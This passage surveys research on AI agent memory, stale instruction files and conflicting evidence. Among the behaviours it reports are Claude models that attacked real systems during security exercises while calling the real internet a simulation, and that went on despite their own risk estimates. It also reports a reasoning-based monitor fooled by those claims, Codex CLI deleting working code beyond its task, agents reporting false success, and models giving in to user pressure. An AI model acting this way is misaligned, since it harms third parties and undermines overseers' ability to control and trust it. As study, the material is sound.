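Suppose a household agent stores the rule "search the cabinets before the counter". On its next task it opens six cabinets, then finds the mug on the counter and succeeds. A model that later draws lessons from this run may write the same rule again, because the run shows a cabinet search followed by success. Deleting the first copy of the rule doesn't prevent this, because the run is still in the store. Wang and colleagues use the term **error reproduction** for cases like this, where a model writes the error afresh into a new lesson. It differs from error propagation, in which the agent reuses a faulty record.

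Their proposed design, Anti-Persistence, keeps runs and their outcomes but no lessons. For each task, the agent uses retrieved runs in one of four ways:

- read the runs as they are
- extract useful patterns of action from successful runs
- write a plan based on successful runs
- write warnings based on failed runs, with one success for contrast if available

The system discards any patterns, plan or warnings once the task is over. To choose among the four options, it normally looks up the ten most similar past attempts and gives each option a score:

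score = average reward + 0.5 × √(ln N / n)

N is the number of attempts the system looked up, and n is how many of them used that option. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, minus 0.05 if the option needed an extra call to the model. Similar and recent attempts count for more in the average. The second term is larger for options with less evidence. When N is 10, an option used twice gets a bonus of 0.54 and one used four times gets 0.38, so the less-tried option scores higher unless its average reward is at least 0.16 lower. The system also chooses at random 10% of the time, and uses each option's overall record when the ten attempts aren't similar enough.

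Wang and colleagues gave each agent ten rounds of 50 practice tasks and tested it on tasks outside the practice set. They used ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of elementary science experiments. The table shows average success over three repetitions.

| Model and benchmark | No memory | Stored runs | Stored lessons | Both | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 54.7% |
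| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3% | 45.3% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 46.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4% | 20.0% | 18.9% | 7.2% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4% | 84.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0% | 50.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2% | 43.8% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
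| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3% | 48.0% | 45.3% | 51.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2% | 51.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 54.1% |

Anti-Persistence had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations. Both exceptions were with Gemma. Storing both runs and lessons did better on ScienceWorld, and Reflexion, an older method based on written reflections, did best on ALFWorld, with 98.0%. Both margins were small compared with the variation between repetitions.

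These comparisons don't isolate the effect of discarding lessons, because Anti-Persistence also selects how to use each set of runs. A narrower test had the agent write the same kinds of guidance and varied only whether the system kept it. Discarding the guidance raised Llama's success rate from 26.7% to 54.7% on ALFWorld and from 34.0% to 46.3% on WebShop. Qwen gained 3.3 and 6.7 points, respectively. Keeping lessons clearly hurt performance here, but not necessarily because the agent reproduced past errors. Old lessons may have displaced more useful material, or the search may have retrieved them for the wrong tasks.

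### The evidence for error reproduction

To check directly whether errors carry over into new lessons, Wang and colleagues traced which stored lessons the agent had seen during the runs that produced each new one. They flagged a lesson as harmful if tasks that used it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings, lessons derived from a flagged lesson were more likely than others to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points.

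Repeated errors could explain this result, but so could task difficulty. A sound lesson about a hard kind of task will often accompany failures, and so will new lessons drawn from similar tasks. The audit didn't establish that a descendant repeated its ancestor's mistake. The paper also gives no group sizes, and its researchers hadn't checked the totals against the detailed logs. A direct test would be to plant a known false rule, delete it after some tasks, and compare how often it reappears with how often it arises in an agent that never had it.

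An agent that discards every lesson loses the useful ones too. On 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, Qwen succeeded 23% of the time without written skills, 40% with useful ones and 20% with versions that contained a wrong rule. When GPT-5.5 checked each lesson before it was stored, success with stored lessons on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the checked lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

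Whether runs or lessons work better also depends on the task. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) compared a simple search, which retrieves the most similar past runs in full, with four systems that process past experience. In tests with a small Qwen model, distilled workflows or strategies could beat full runs on web tasks, where runs are long. On tool-calling tasks, several of the processed memories did worse than the simple search.

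### Does memory help on balance?

Despite these findings, agents with memory still do better on average than agents without it. Across Wang and colleagues' nine combinations, agents averaged 40.6% without memory, 49.0% with stored lessons and 53.5% with stored runs. *STRATA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven memory systems on four benchmarks with two DeepSeek models. Six of the seven beat the agent without memory on every benchmark.

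The seventh, Hermes, sometimes did much worse than an agent without memory. With the stronger model, it completed 35.8% of one set of AppWorld tasks, compared with 66.9% for the agent without memory. On a family of ScienceWorld tasks about finding living things, it scored −80 with one model and −100 with the other, although an agent without memory could solve them. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to Hermes copying a concrete procedure from a similar-looking task with a different goal.

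Similarity is a good guide to reuse when the features that the search compares also determine the right action. A run that put a clean plate on a table will usually work for a clean bowl. Similarity becomes a trap when a small difference in the request reverses the action, as in "heat the tin until it melts" and "cool the tin until it solidifies". The system that Zhu and colleagues built, also called STRATA, tries to catch such differences by adding labels for the operation and the object to its similarity score:

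similarity = 0.40 × content + 0.25 × goal + 0.30 × labels + 0.05 × shared words

Suppose the two tin tasks score 0.95 for content, 0.90 for goal and 0.80 for shared words. They share the label "tin" but not "heat" or "cool", so one label out of three matches and the total is about 0.75, compared with about 0.95 if the labels were identical. The lower score is still far above the system's cut-off of 0.35, so the search could return the wrong run.

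STRATA links records of opposite tasks and shows the agent a warning not to confuse them. It scored 96.7 on ScienceWorld with these links but 78.7 without them, slightly below the 80.6 of an agent with no memory. The test had only 23 tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain. The links rely on a fixed list of opposites (heat and cool, create and delete) and would miss a pair such as "lock" and "unlock".

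An agent that reuses stored records risks more than copying the wrong procedure. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) examined coding tasks that agents solved without memory but failed with it. In some, a record about checking work gave the agent false confidence, so it relied on superficial checks and missed part of the specification. In others, the agent applied a generally good practice where the task called for something else.

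A partly outdated record can still be useful. *MemTransfer* (2026) tested agents that navigate simulated spaces and found that past runs still helped after the experimenters blocked part of the remembered route. An agent that meets a blocked path has clear evidence that the record is wrong there, and the rest of the route may still help.

### A success whose conditions have changed

Suppose a school secretary asks an agent in January to order 20 reams of paper. The supplier sells paper in boxes of five reams, so the agent enters 4 in the quantity field. The paper arrives, and the system stores the run as a success. Over the summer, the supplier starts selling single reams but keeps the same form. In September, the secretary makes the same request, and the search returns the January run as a near-perfect match. The agent enters 4 again, the form accepts it, and the agent reports that it has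 ordered 20 reams, but the school receives only four.

A filter that counts an accepted form as a success will store this run too. In November the agent finds two runs that agree on 4, but the second is a copy of the first and adds no evidence. A strict filter in January wouldn't have helped, because the January run was correct.

The agent could have allowed for the record's age. If suppliers change how they sell an item in 3% of months, the chance that an eight-month-old run still applies is 0.97^8, or about 78%. That makes 4 a good first guess but leaves a 22% chance of a large shortage, which the agent could rule out by reading the unit on the confirmation page. It would also have helped if the record had been "twenty reams at five to a box makes 4" instead of "enter 4", because the agent could then have seen that it needed to check whether the paper still came in boxes of five.

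Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, tested a close equivalent with six models and small calendar, task-list and mail services. After an agent had completed one task, they changed a detail of the service without announcing it. In one case, they renamed the calendar's field for participants from "attendees" to "guests". An agent that had used the old version still wrote "attendees", even though the current tool definition listed "guests". The service accepted the request and saved an event with no participants, and the agent reported success.

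Some of the changes reversed the meaning of a number, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest. When the documentation didn't explain the number, agents succeeded 63% of the time with no experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with outdated experience. When the documentation was complete, agents with no experience succeeded on 88% to 100% of tasks, and those with outdated experience on only 26% to 49%. Experienced agents searched the documentation before acting in at most 6% of their runs, whether or not their experience was still valid. Outdated experience also did harm when it came from a memory file, retrieved notes or a saved script, though less than when the earlier task was still in the conversation.

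A few outdated lines in stored runs can make an agent do much worse than it would without the runs. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model ten successful past runs for each of 134 ALFWorld tasks. The runs used an older format for some commands. The model's success rate was 72.4% without the runs and 20.1% with them. Updating the commands, which changed 19 of 877 lines, raised the success rate to 82.1%. Shortening the runs to about an eighth of their length without updating the commands raised it only to 23.1%, so length wasn't the main problem.

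### Checking before reuse

A developer who doesn't train agents to use retrieved runs differently can still change what the agent reads or require it to check its work. Xu and colleagues found that when the documentation was complete, announcing an update raised the success rate of agents with outdated experience only from 46% to 50%. Placing an instruction to read the documentation next to the request raised it to 99%. When the documentation was incomplete, the same instruction left success at 25% because the documentation didn't contain the answer.

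Telling the agent to read back what the service had saved and correct any mismatch worked whether the documentation was complete (91% success) or incomplete (69%), but it took more than twice as many model calls as agents with valid experience needed. Experience-following can also help, because agents copy checks as well as mistakes. When the researchers wrote the example of an earlier task themselves and included a step that read back the result, 84% of runs repeated the check and 88% succeeded, even though the rest of the example was out of date.

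The way an agent stores a lesson can also prompt it to check the lesson before reusing it. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes three runs in which Claude Opus 5 played a puzzle game whose horizontal control reversed between some levels. All three carried the old direction into a level where it was wrong. Two then rewrote their scripts to take the direction as an input each time, and at the next reversal they tried both directions and found the right one within a few actions. The third corrected the stored direction but kept it as a fact, and it failed again when the control reversed.

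## When notes and briefings contradict what the model observes

An agent often can't tell that conditions have changed since an old run it is reusing, but it can usually check a project's notes or a briefing about its surroundings by opening the files or looking at the results of its own actions. Yet coding agents follow outdated notes even after reading the code that contradicts them. In 2026, two Claude models that had been told they had no internet access kept describing the real internet as a simulation.

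### Outdated instruction files

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, both coding agents, load a project's instruction file at the start of every session. Developers record how to build the project and which conventions to follow in this file, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, but they seldom update it. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of such files had never changed after the first version. An unchanged file may still be accurate, but another survey cited in the paper found that instruction files in 23.0% of 356 public repositories referred to code that no longer existed.

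Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects to see what agents do with such a file. Each project had three to eight working modules that all used one convention, and an instruction file that called for another. For example, the file might contain the line "Use print() for progress messages" when every module used Python's logging system. Xu and Wu asked the agents to add a feature that involved four or five such choices, without mentioning conventions in the request. For each of the 16 kinds of choice, some projects swapped the convention in the code with the one in the file, so a model's own preferences could not explain the result.

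Each agent did every project twice as it stood and twice with an extra sentence in the user's personal instruction file, for 320 runs. The sentence was an instruction to give existing code precedence over documentation and to report any inconsistencies. Claude Code ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI on GPT-6 Sol.

| Agent | Extra sentence | Choices that followed the code | Runs that reported the conflict | Runs that rewrote existing code | Runs that passed the tests |
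|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | 7.5% | 79 of 80 | 0 | 100% |
| Claude Code | Yes | 94.4% | 80 of 80 | 0 | 100% |
| Codex CLI | No | 0.8% | 2 of 80 | 20 | 78.8% |
| Codex CLI | Yes | 88.3% | 80 of 80 | 0 | 100% |

Without the sentence, 90.1% of the two agents' choices followed the outdated file and 4.2% followed the code. Both agents usually followed the file in 14 of the 16 kinds of choice. The exceptions were how to store money and how to handle configuration, where Claude Code followed the file less than half the time. With the sentence, 91.4% of the two agents' choices followed the code.

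In 20 runs, Codex CLI also changed the existing modules to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

### Noticing a conflict without acting on it

In the 79 runs where Claude Code reported the conflict, 86.2% of its choices still followed the file. One reply listed the modules that used logging and described them as violating CLAUDE.md, so the model had detected the mismatch but treated the code as the error. Codex CLI must also have detected the mismatch in at least the 20 runs where it rewrote the code, although it almost never mentioned it.

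Models may fail to mention conflicts more often than Claude Code's results suggest. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on short tasks with conflicting one-line instructions. Of the replies that followed one of the instructions, at most 2.92% mentioned the conflict or hedged. The researchers searched for fixed keywords, so they may have missed some mentions, and many of the tasks called for only a tool call or a short output.

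Models also differ in how readily they report a problem. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) removed every value that a programming task depended on. In all eight runs, Claude Opus reported that it was blocked. Claude Haiku did so in one of eight, and GPT-5 never did and carried on with guesses.

Agents can also reach the right conclusion and then abandon it. In *KC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents facing conflicting information, a database listed one valid phone number and another marked "Not in Use". Some models correctly ruled out the second number. But when a simulated user kept insisting on the second number, models such as GPT-5.1 used it in a later action.

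### Does the file win because it outranks the code?

Xu and Wu attribute their result to the way agents receive the instruction file and the code. Claude Code puts the instruction file in a user message, after a statement that the file's instructions override default behaviour and that the model must follow them exactly. The code arrives as tool output, which developers train models to rank below user messages. The model therefore gives an outdated line in the instruction file the same priority as a real instruction.

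This explanation predicts that agents will follow the file even after noticing the conflict, and that a higher-priority rule about which source to prefer will reverse this behavior. Both predictions held, but neither is a demanding test. Almost any explanation would predict that agents obey such a rule. The experiment also never changed how the file or the code reached the model. Agents may have followed the file because it contained commands and the code didn't.

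Mohammadi and colleagues had earlier found the same behaviour with a style guide stored among the project's ordinary files. Agents followed the guide over contradicting code on every contested decision in 39 trials, even when it prescribed worse practices, such as storing money as decimal fractions that computers round. The agents apparently had to open both the guide and the code with a tool, so the guide's role label gave it no advantage. But the tasks seem to have included an instruction to reread the guide, which may have given it the user's authority. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether authority, the form of the text or the order of reading caused this behaviour.

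Laddha and colleagues separated these factors by keeping the wording of instructions fixed and changing only how they were delivered. The model gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model trained to respect the ranking of roles, followed a user's instruction over a conflicting one in a tool result 69% of the time. Qwen3-14B without reasoning did so 53% of the time. If rank alone decided such conflicts, the models should have followed the user's instruction nearly every time.

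Even putting a policy in the system message did not reliably help it prevail. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the policy prevailed 6 to 49 percentage points less often when it came first in the system message than when the same labelled text came first in a user message. The system message also contained the tool definitions, which may have weakened the policy's effect.

The instruction file's rank probably contributes to its advantage, but phrasing a line as a command seems to matter too. Researchers could test this directly by putting the same outdated line in the instruction file in some runs and in an ordinary document that the agent opens itself in others.

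### What the project's owner wants

Following the file may be what the owner wants. A team that has decided to replace print with logging may write the new rule first and convert the old modules later. An agent that copied the old modules would add to the team's work. Xu and Wu designed their files to represent outdated ones, but each convention appeared sometimes in the file and sometimes in the code, so the agents couldn't tell from the conventions alone which was newer.

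Uniform code is some evidence against a migration, because some modules would normally have changed already if one were under way. If each module had a one-in-three chance of having been converted, the chance that none had would be about 30% in a project with three modules and 4% in one with eight. However, the team may be planning a migration that it hasn't started yet.

An agent working unattended can't ask the user about a mismatch. Claude Code followed the written rule and reported the mismatch, which is close to what Anthropic asks of Claude when it disagrees with a user. Codex CLI's behaviour is harder to defend because the user had asked for a feature, and in a quarter of runs the agent also rewrote working modules, usually breaking the project's tests.

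The added sentence has the opposite risk. In a project that really is migrating, it would make agents keep writing code in the old style, though the conflicts they report would at least alert the team. Xu and Wu did not test such a project.

### Do instruction files help at all?

Controlled studies have found that instruction files have little effect on whether coding agents solve their tasks. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four agents on 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from less-known projects whose developers had written instruction files. Compared with having no file, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average. Files written by a language model lowered it by 0.5 points on the popular projects and 2 points on the others. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the model-written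 files increased costs by 20% to 23%.

The agents did follow the files. They used the package manager uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also detected no gain in correctness on three Python projects, though it could rule out only gains larger than about 10 to 15 points.

Tests of whether code works don't check most conventions, so a file could serve its main purpose without raising these scores. Mohammadi and colleagues measured directly whether agents followed conventions, using code that demonstrated the better practice throughout. Agents wrote the better form in 100% of decisions when a style guide agreed with the code, 33% when there was no guide, and 0% when the guide called for the worse form. Code alone had a weak influence even when nothing contradicted it, which may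 be another reason agents so readily follow files over code.

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated file is better than keeping it. This holds when the whole file is wrong, as theirs was, but most real files are only partly out of date. If a fraction q of equally important rules is wrong and the agent follows them all, it makes the better choice in a fraction 1 − q of decisions. On these figures, keeping the file is better than deleting it until about two-thirds of its rules are wrong, and correcting the wrong rules is better than either.

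### Models that took the real internet for a simulation

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. Two of the models, Claude Mythos 5 and an unnamed internal research model, repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation.

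In July, Anthropic first suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew this explanation in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they said, and that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on.

Anthropic showed fresh copies of each model the evidence from that model's run, one piece at a time. The copies of Mythos 5 judged that 79% of the tool results probably came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled them that way for only 1% of its actions. It treated them as part of the simulation 72% of the time and ignored the question 27% of the time. For the period when the internal model was actively testing whether the internet was real, the figures were 66% for the fresh copies and 31% in the run.

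These gaps probably overstate the bias, because the fresh copies answered a direct question and had not read the briefing. A model whose operators say it has no internet access has good reason to start out nearly certain that it is in a simulation, and a good simulation would look real. But enough evidence should still change its mind, and Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions in which it could have seen some. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each realistic sign is only twice as likely on the real internet. Seven independent signs would then make the real internet more likely, because 2^7 is 128, which is greater than 99.

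A misreading of the evidence can't fully explain what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic replayed the run from just before the model committed to its harmful plan and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead with the plan about as often as before.

In another replay, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When asked why it was continuing despite that risk, it lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less. Even a 5% chance of harming strangers would have been a good reason to stop and check.

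A line explicitly stating that the server was on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route, but it still looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays. A reminder to stay within the assigned task worked 90% of the time when it came last in the context, but 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns followed it. The model's earlier steps seem to have led it to continue on the same course, as they do in other long tasks.

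The unfinished task may have mattered as much as the briefing. The internal model's assigned target had shut down, leaving the model no legitimate way to finish. When Anthropic replayed the task with instructions that let the model quit without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of finding the target gone. The briefing contained a convenient explanation of the evidence, and the pressure to finish gave the model a reason to prefer it. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, but it notes that many of its training environments are simulations, which may bias models towards assuming they are in one.

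Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was in scope for the exercise. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed the model's behaviour, but a notice that access was not permitted reduced how often it acted on the target from about 69% to 23%.

Software that monitored Mythos 5 by reading its reasoning also wrongly accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated, so it flagged about 1% of the model's actions. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

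In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only when they had concluded that they were in a simulation. They were right, so it is hard to predict what they would do on the real internet.

### Captions and images

Models that read images as well as text face a similar conflict when a caption doesn't match the picture. *Words or Vision* (2025) tested ten such models and found that they trusted text too much when it disagreed with an image, a tendency it calls "blind faith in text". The tendency was slightly weaker in larger models. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) used pairs such as a picture of a dog captioned "A photo of a cat" and asked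 models what either the image or the caption showed. Models often favoured one source regardless of which they were asked about, but some favoured the caption and others the image.

The difficulty of the picture also matters. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), prompts gave the wrong number of objects in an image. The models stopped correcting the number as the true count rose, perhaps because they were less sure of their own count.

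Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer a formula that explains much of this variation. They gave four small open models 2,765 questions, each with a passage and an image that supported different answers. They blurred the images and replaced words in the passages to weaken each source by degrees. The formula predicts the log-odds of the text's answer against the image's, which is the natural logarithm of the odds:

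log-odds = prior + (text weight × text evidence) + (image weight × image evidence)

The prior is the log-odds the model gives the text's answer over the image's when it sees neither source. The evidence from a source is how far it shifts those log-odds when shown alone, so it is positive for the text and negative for the image. Suppose the prior is 0, the text evidence is 3 and the image evidence is −1.5. If the model gives text a weight of 0.6 and images a weight of 1, the log-odds are 0.6 × 3 − 1 × 1.5 = 0.3, or odds of about 1.35 to 1 for the text's answer. The model follows the text even though it gives images more weight, because the text evidence is twice as strong.

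In the experiment, with clean inputs, the text evidence was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence, because the passages stated the answer and the images needed interpreting. But Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash gave text only 0.56 to 0.68 times the weight they gave images. Qwen3.5-4B still leaned towards the text on photographs of real-world scenes, where the gap in evidence strength was widest, and towards the image on scanned documents, where it was narrowest.

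The formula explained 69% to 86% of the variation in preferences, even for combinations of blur and garbled text it had not been fitted to. A rule in which the model simply follows the more convincing source did much worse.

This doesn't rule out that the models trust text too much. "Evidence" here means how strongly a source moves the model, whether or not it should, so a model that believes any caption it reads would score as having strong text evidence rather than a biased weight. Barua and colleagues also treated neither answer as correct, so their results can't show how often following the text was a mistake.

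### Refusing to believe the date

A model can also reject supplied evidence about the present because it conflicts with the model's training. Anthropic's September report contains two examples. While testing whether the internet was real, the internal research model thought the June 2026 date it had found might not be real and the whole exercise might be running in a "future-dated" replica. In a later simulated test, a model read that the date was 1 August 2026 but argued that security certificates on the real internet would be dated 2025, because that was the year "in reality".

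The second model was in a simulation, but the date was not evidence of that. A model's training text ends months before its release, and people may then use the model for a year or more, so it should expect any date it is given to be later than the last one it remembers.

Two excerpts can't show how often this happens. Both also come from models arguing that their surroundings were fake, so their disbelief may have been part of that bias rather than a general distrust of dates. The internal research model accepted its operators' false statement that it had no internet access and doubted a true date. Both times, it favoured the interpretation that let it continue the task.

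## Methods for training and steering deference

Developers can adjust how much a model relies on supplied material by changing its training examples, the answers it is rewarded for, or the word probabilities it computes as it answers. Many of these methods only increase or only decrease that reliance, so a better score on incorrect documents is hard to interpret without also testing the model on correct ones.

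### Training on altered documents

The earliest method trains a model on passages in which the true answer has been swapped for another, like those Longpre and colleagues used for testing. Training makes the model more likely to answer a question with the altered passage's answer. It counts the memorized answer as wrong on every altered example, so the model can improve only by reading the passage. Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that this reduced reliance on memorized answers. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) uses the same idea, adding a set of counterfactual questions called ConFiQA to the training of a retrieval system.

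The method suits a system with a trustworthy collection, but it rewards only agreement with the text. If a passage says that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, training rewards the model for repeating this and not for answering "Germany". Since no example rewards doubt, the best policy in training is to believe every passage, and the model has no reason to learn which ones are reliable.

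Kim and colleagues describe a 2023 refinement by Li and colleagues, who trained models to answer from a passage when it was informative and from memory when it wasn't. This protects a model from irrelevant text but not from a false passage that appears to answer the question.

True documents can shift a model in the same direction. Lee, Yoon and colleagues compared training with and without a relevant passage in the prompt in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*. Standard training raises P(response | request), while training with a passage raises P(response | request, passage). The models trained with passages kept closer to supplied text, but they stored less knowledge in their weights and drew on it less, which leaves them less to fall back on when a search returns nothing useful.

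### Why instruction tuning can weaken reading

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that instruction tuning at first made models rely more on context that contradicted their memory, but this reliance fell as tuning continued. They found the same pattern with three common training sets and in Llama, Mistral and Pythia models.

Goyal and colleagues trace the reversal to the mix of training examples. Some examples require the supplied text, such as a question about what an email asks for. Others include text the model doesn't need, such as a paragraph about Paris followed by a question about the capital of France. Early in training, the model makes its largest errors on the examples that require the text, so these affect the weights most. Once it does well on these, most of the remaining improvement comes from examples it can answer from memory, and training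 strengthens its reliance on memory instead. Remedies based on this explanation brought limited gains.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, also found that tuning can weaken a model's ability to extract information from supplied text. Examples that depend on such text were rare in all three training sets they examined. They added a special token to those examples and used it again at test time, which improved most scores, including those on three direct tests of reading. However, someone has to decide when a prompt needs the token.

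Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) later compared three small models before and after tuning in *Rewired or Gated?*. They gave each version false statements about athletes, companies, capitals and languages. The table shows how often each version followed the false text.

| Model | One sentence, before tuning | One sentence, after tuning | Passage, before tuning | Passage, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
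| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuning made the models much more resistant to a bare assertion but barely changed their response to a coherent passage. The attention heads that mattered were mostly the same before and after, so tuning seems to have changed how strongly they act.

These results fit the later decline that Goyal and colleagues observed, but comparing only the start and end points can't reveal an earlier rise. Pandere and colleagues call the added resistance calibrated because the statements were false. But they didn't test true statements that contradicted a model's memory, so the tuned models may have become more resistant to short claims, whether true or false.

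### Situated faithfulness

Huang and colleagues measure situated faithfulness by testing every question with a right document and a wrong one:

situated faithfulness = (accuracy with right documents + accuracy with wrong documents) / 2

A wrong document can't help a model answer a question it doesn't know. The highest possible score is therefore the average of 100% and the model's accuracy without documents.

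In **rule-based** methods, the model answers once from memory and once from the document, and a fixed rule picks one answer. The rule may use the model's judgment of whether its own answer is correct, or of whether the document is. It may also compare the probabilities of the two answers, or keep the remembered answer whenever the model's confidence in it exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5.

This threshold on the model's own confidence worked best, beating a threshold on confidence in the document's answer by 9 to 14 points. This suggests that models judge their own knowledge better than they judge a document. But the rule ignores how reliable the source is. A model that is 70% sure of its answer would keep it even against a source reliable enough that its confidence should fall to 11%.

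In the **self-guided** methods, a prompt warns the model that the document may be wrong and lets it choose between its own answer and the document's. One version asks only for a final answer. The other has the model write out the facts behind its own answer, check the document against them, and then choose. The table gives average scores over six question sets.

| Method | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B |
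|---|---|---|---|
| Document added to the prompt | 51.7% | 53.9% | 51.0% |
| Threshold on own confidence | 66.9% | 74.3% | 58.7% |
| Best self-guided prompt | 69.5% | 78.1% | 55.7% |
| Preference training | not tested | not tested | 62.4% |
| Highest possible score | 79.5% | 85.4% | 73.7% |

For the preference training, Huang and colleagues had Llama write two pieces of reasoning about each conflict between its answer and a document. When its answer was wrong, they gave it a correct document and asked it to explain why the document was right. They then told it, falsely, that its own answer was right and asked it to defend that answer. The explanation became the preferred text and the defence the rejected one. When Llama's answer was right, they gave it an incorrect document and reversed the procedure, so the preferred text supported Llama's answer.

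They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × (gain for preferred text − gain for rejected text))

A text's gain is the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability when training began. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. The loss falls as the preferred text's gain increases relative to the rejected text's. Huang and colleagues also added a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred text.

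Training raised Llama's score with written reasoning from 53.5% to 62.4%. In one case, a false document described Richard Daley as mayor of Philadelphia for 21 years. Before training, the model correctly listed Daley's years as mayor of Chicago but still answered "Philadelphia", because the document gave specific details. After training, it answered "Chicago".

The training also caused some under-deference. Averaged across the six sets, accuracy with right documents was 82.5%, compared with 91.8% when the document was simply added to the prompt. With wrong documents, it was 42.3%, compared with 10.2%. On these figures, the simple prompt does better overall once more than about 77% of documents are right. The largest loss was on FreshQA, which includes questions about changing facts. Its accuracy with right documents was 70.0%, compared with 91.3% for the simple prompt.

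The model wrote the preferred reasoning in the training pairs after being told the verdict, so it may have learned to justify a choice more than to make one.

### Rewarding the right choice of source

Reinforcement learning lets a model try several answers and makes the better ones more likely. A common version, GRPO, compares answers to the same prompt by computing an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

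If a false document leads the model to give four wrong answers, all four rewards are 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing. The model may be able to answer correctly without the document but never produce that answer when the document is in its context.

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) presents a remedy called Knowledgeable-R1. The model answers the question both with and without the document, and training compares all the answers as possible responses to the prompt with the document. If three of the four answers from memory are right and all four answers given with a false document are wrong, the average reward over the eight is 0.375. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.3 and each wrong one about −0.8, so training makes the right answers from memory more likely even when the false document is present.

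Answers based on the document are also compared with each other, which gives them an additional advantage and favours the document when it and the model's memory are both right. The method also reduces the penalty for wrong answers from memory, to as little as 1% of its normal size, so that the model doesn't stop answering from memory too early.

The model trained on equal numbers of right and wrong contexts from ConFiQA. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three question sets.

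| Method | Right documents | Wrong documents |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| Documents, no training | 68.8% | 10.9% |
| GRPO | 78.3% | 24.2% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 77.2% | 36.9% |

Knowledgeable-R1 lost a little performance when the documents were correct, and a different weighting of the training terms could remove most of that loss. It also beat GRPO on incorrect documents when 99% of its training contexts were correct.

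Choosing better between memory and documents can't explain the whole gain. When the documents were wrong, the untrained model would have scored only 28.0%, its accuracy from memory, even if it had always chosen the right source. On one set, nearly half of the trained model's right answers with wrong documents were to questions it had got wrong from memory before training. Training may have improved its recall, since the method also rewards right answers given without documents. The model may also have learned to spot clues left in altered passages, which would help less with ordinary errors.

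Real search results often mix good and bad text. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption* (2026) trains on 1,170 examples of such mixtures. The bad text includes wrong summaries, facts about a similarly named subject, outdated information, hidden instructions and passages that may cause the model to refuse. The training rewards the final answer and gives the model no written solution to imitate.

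### Training a model to decline

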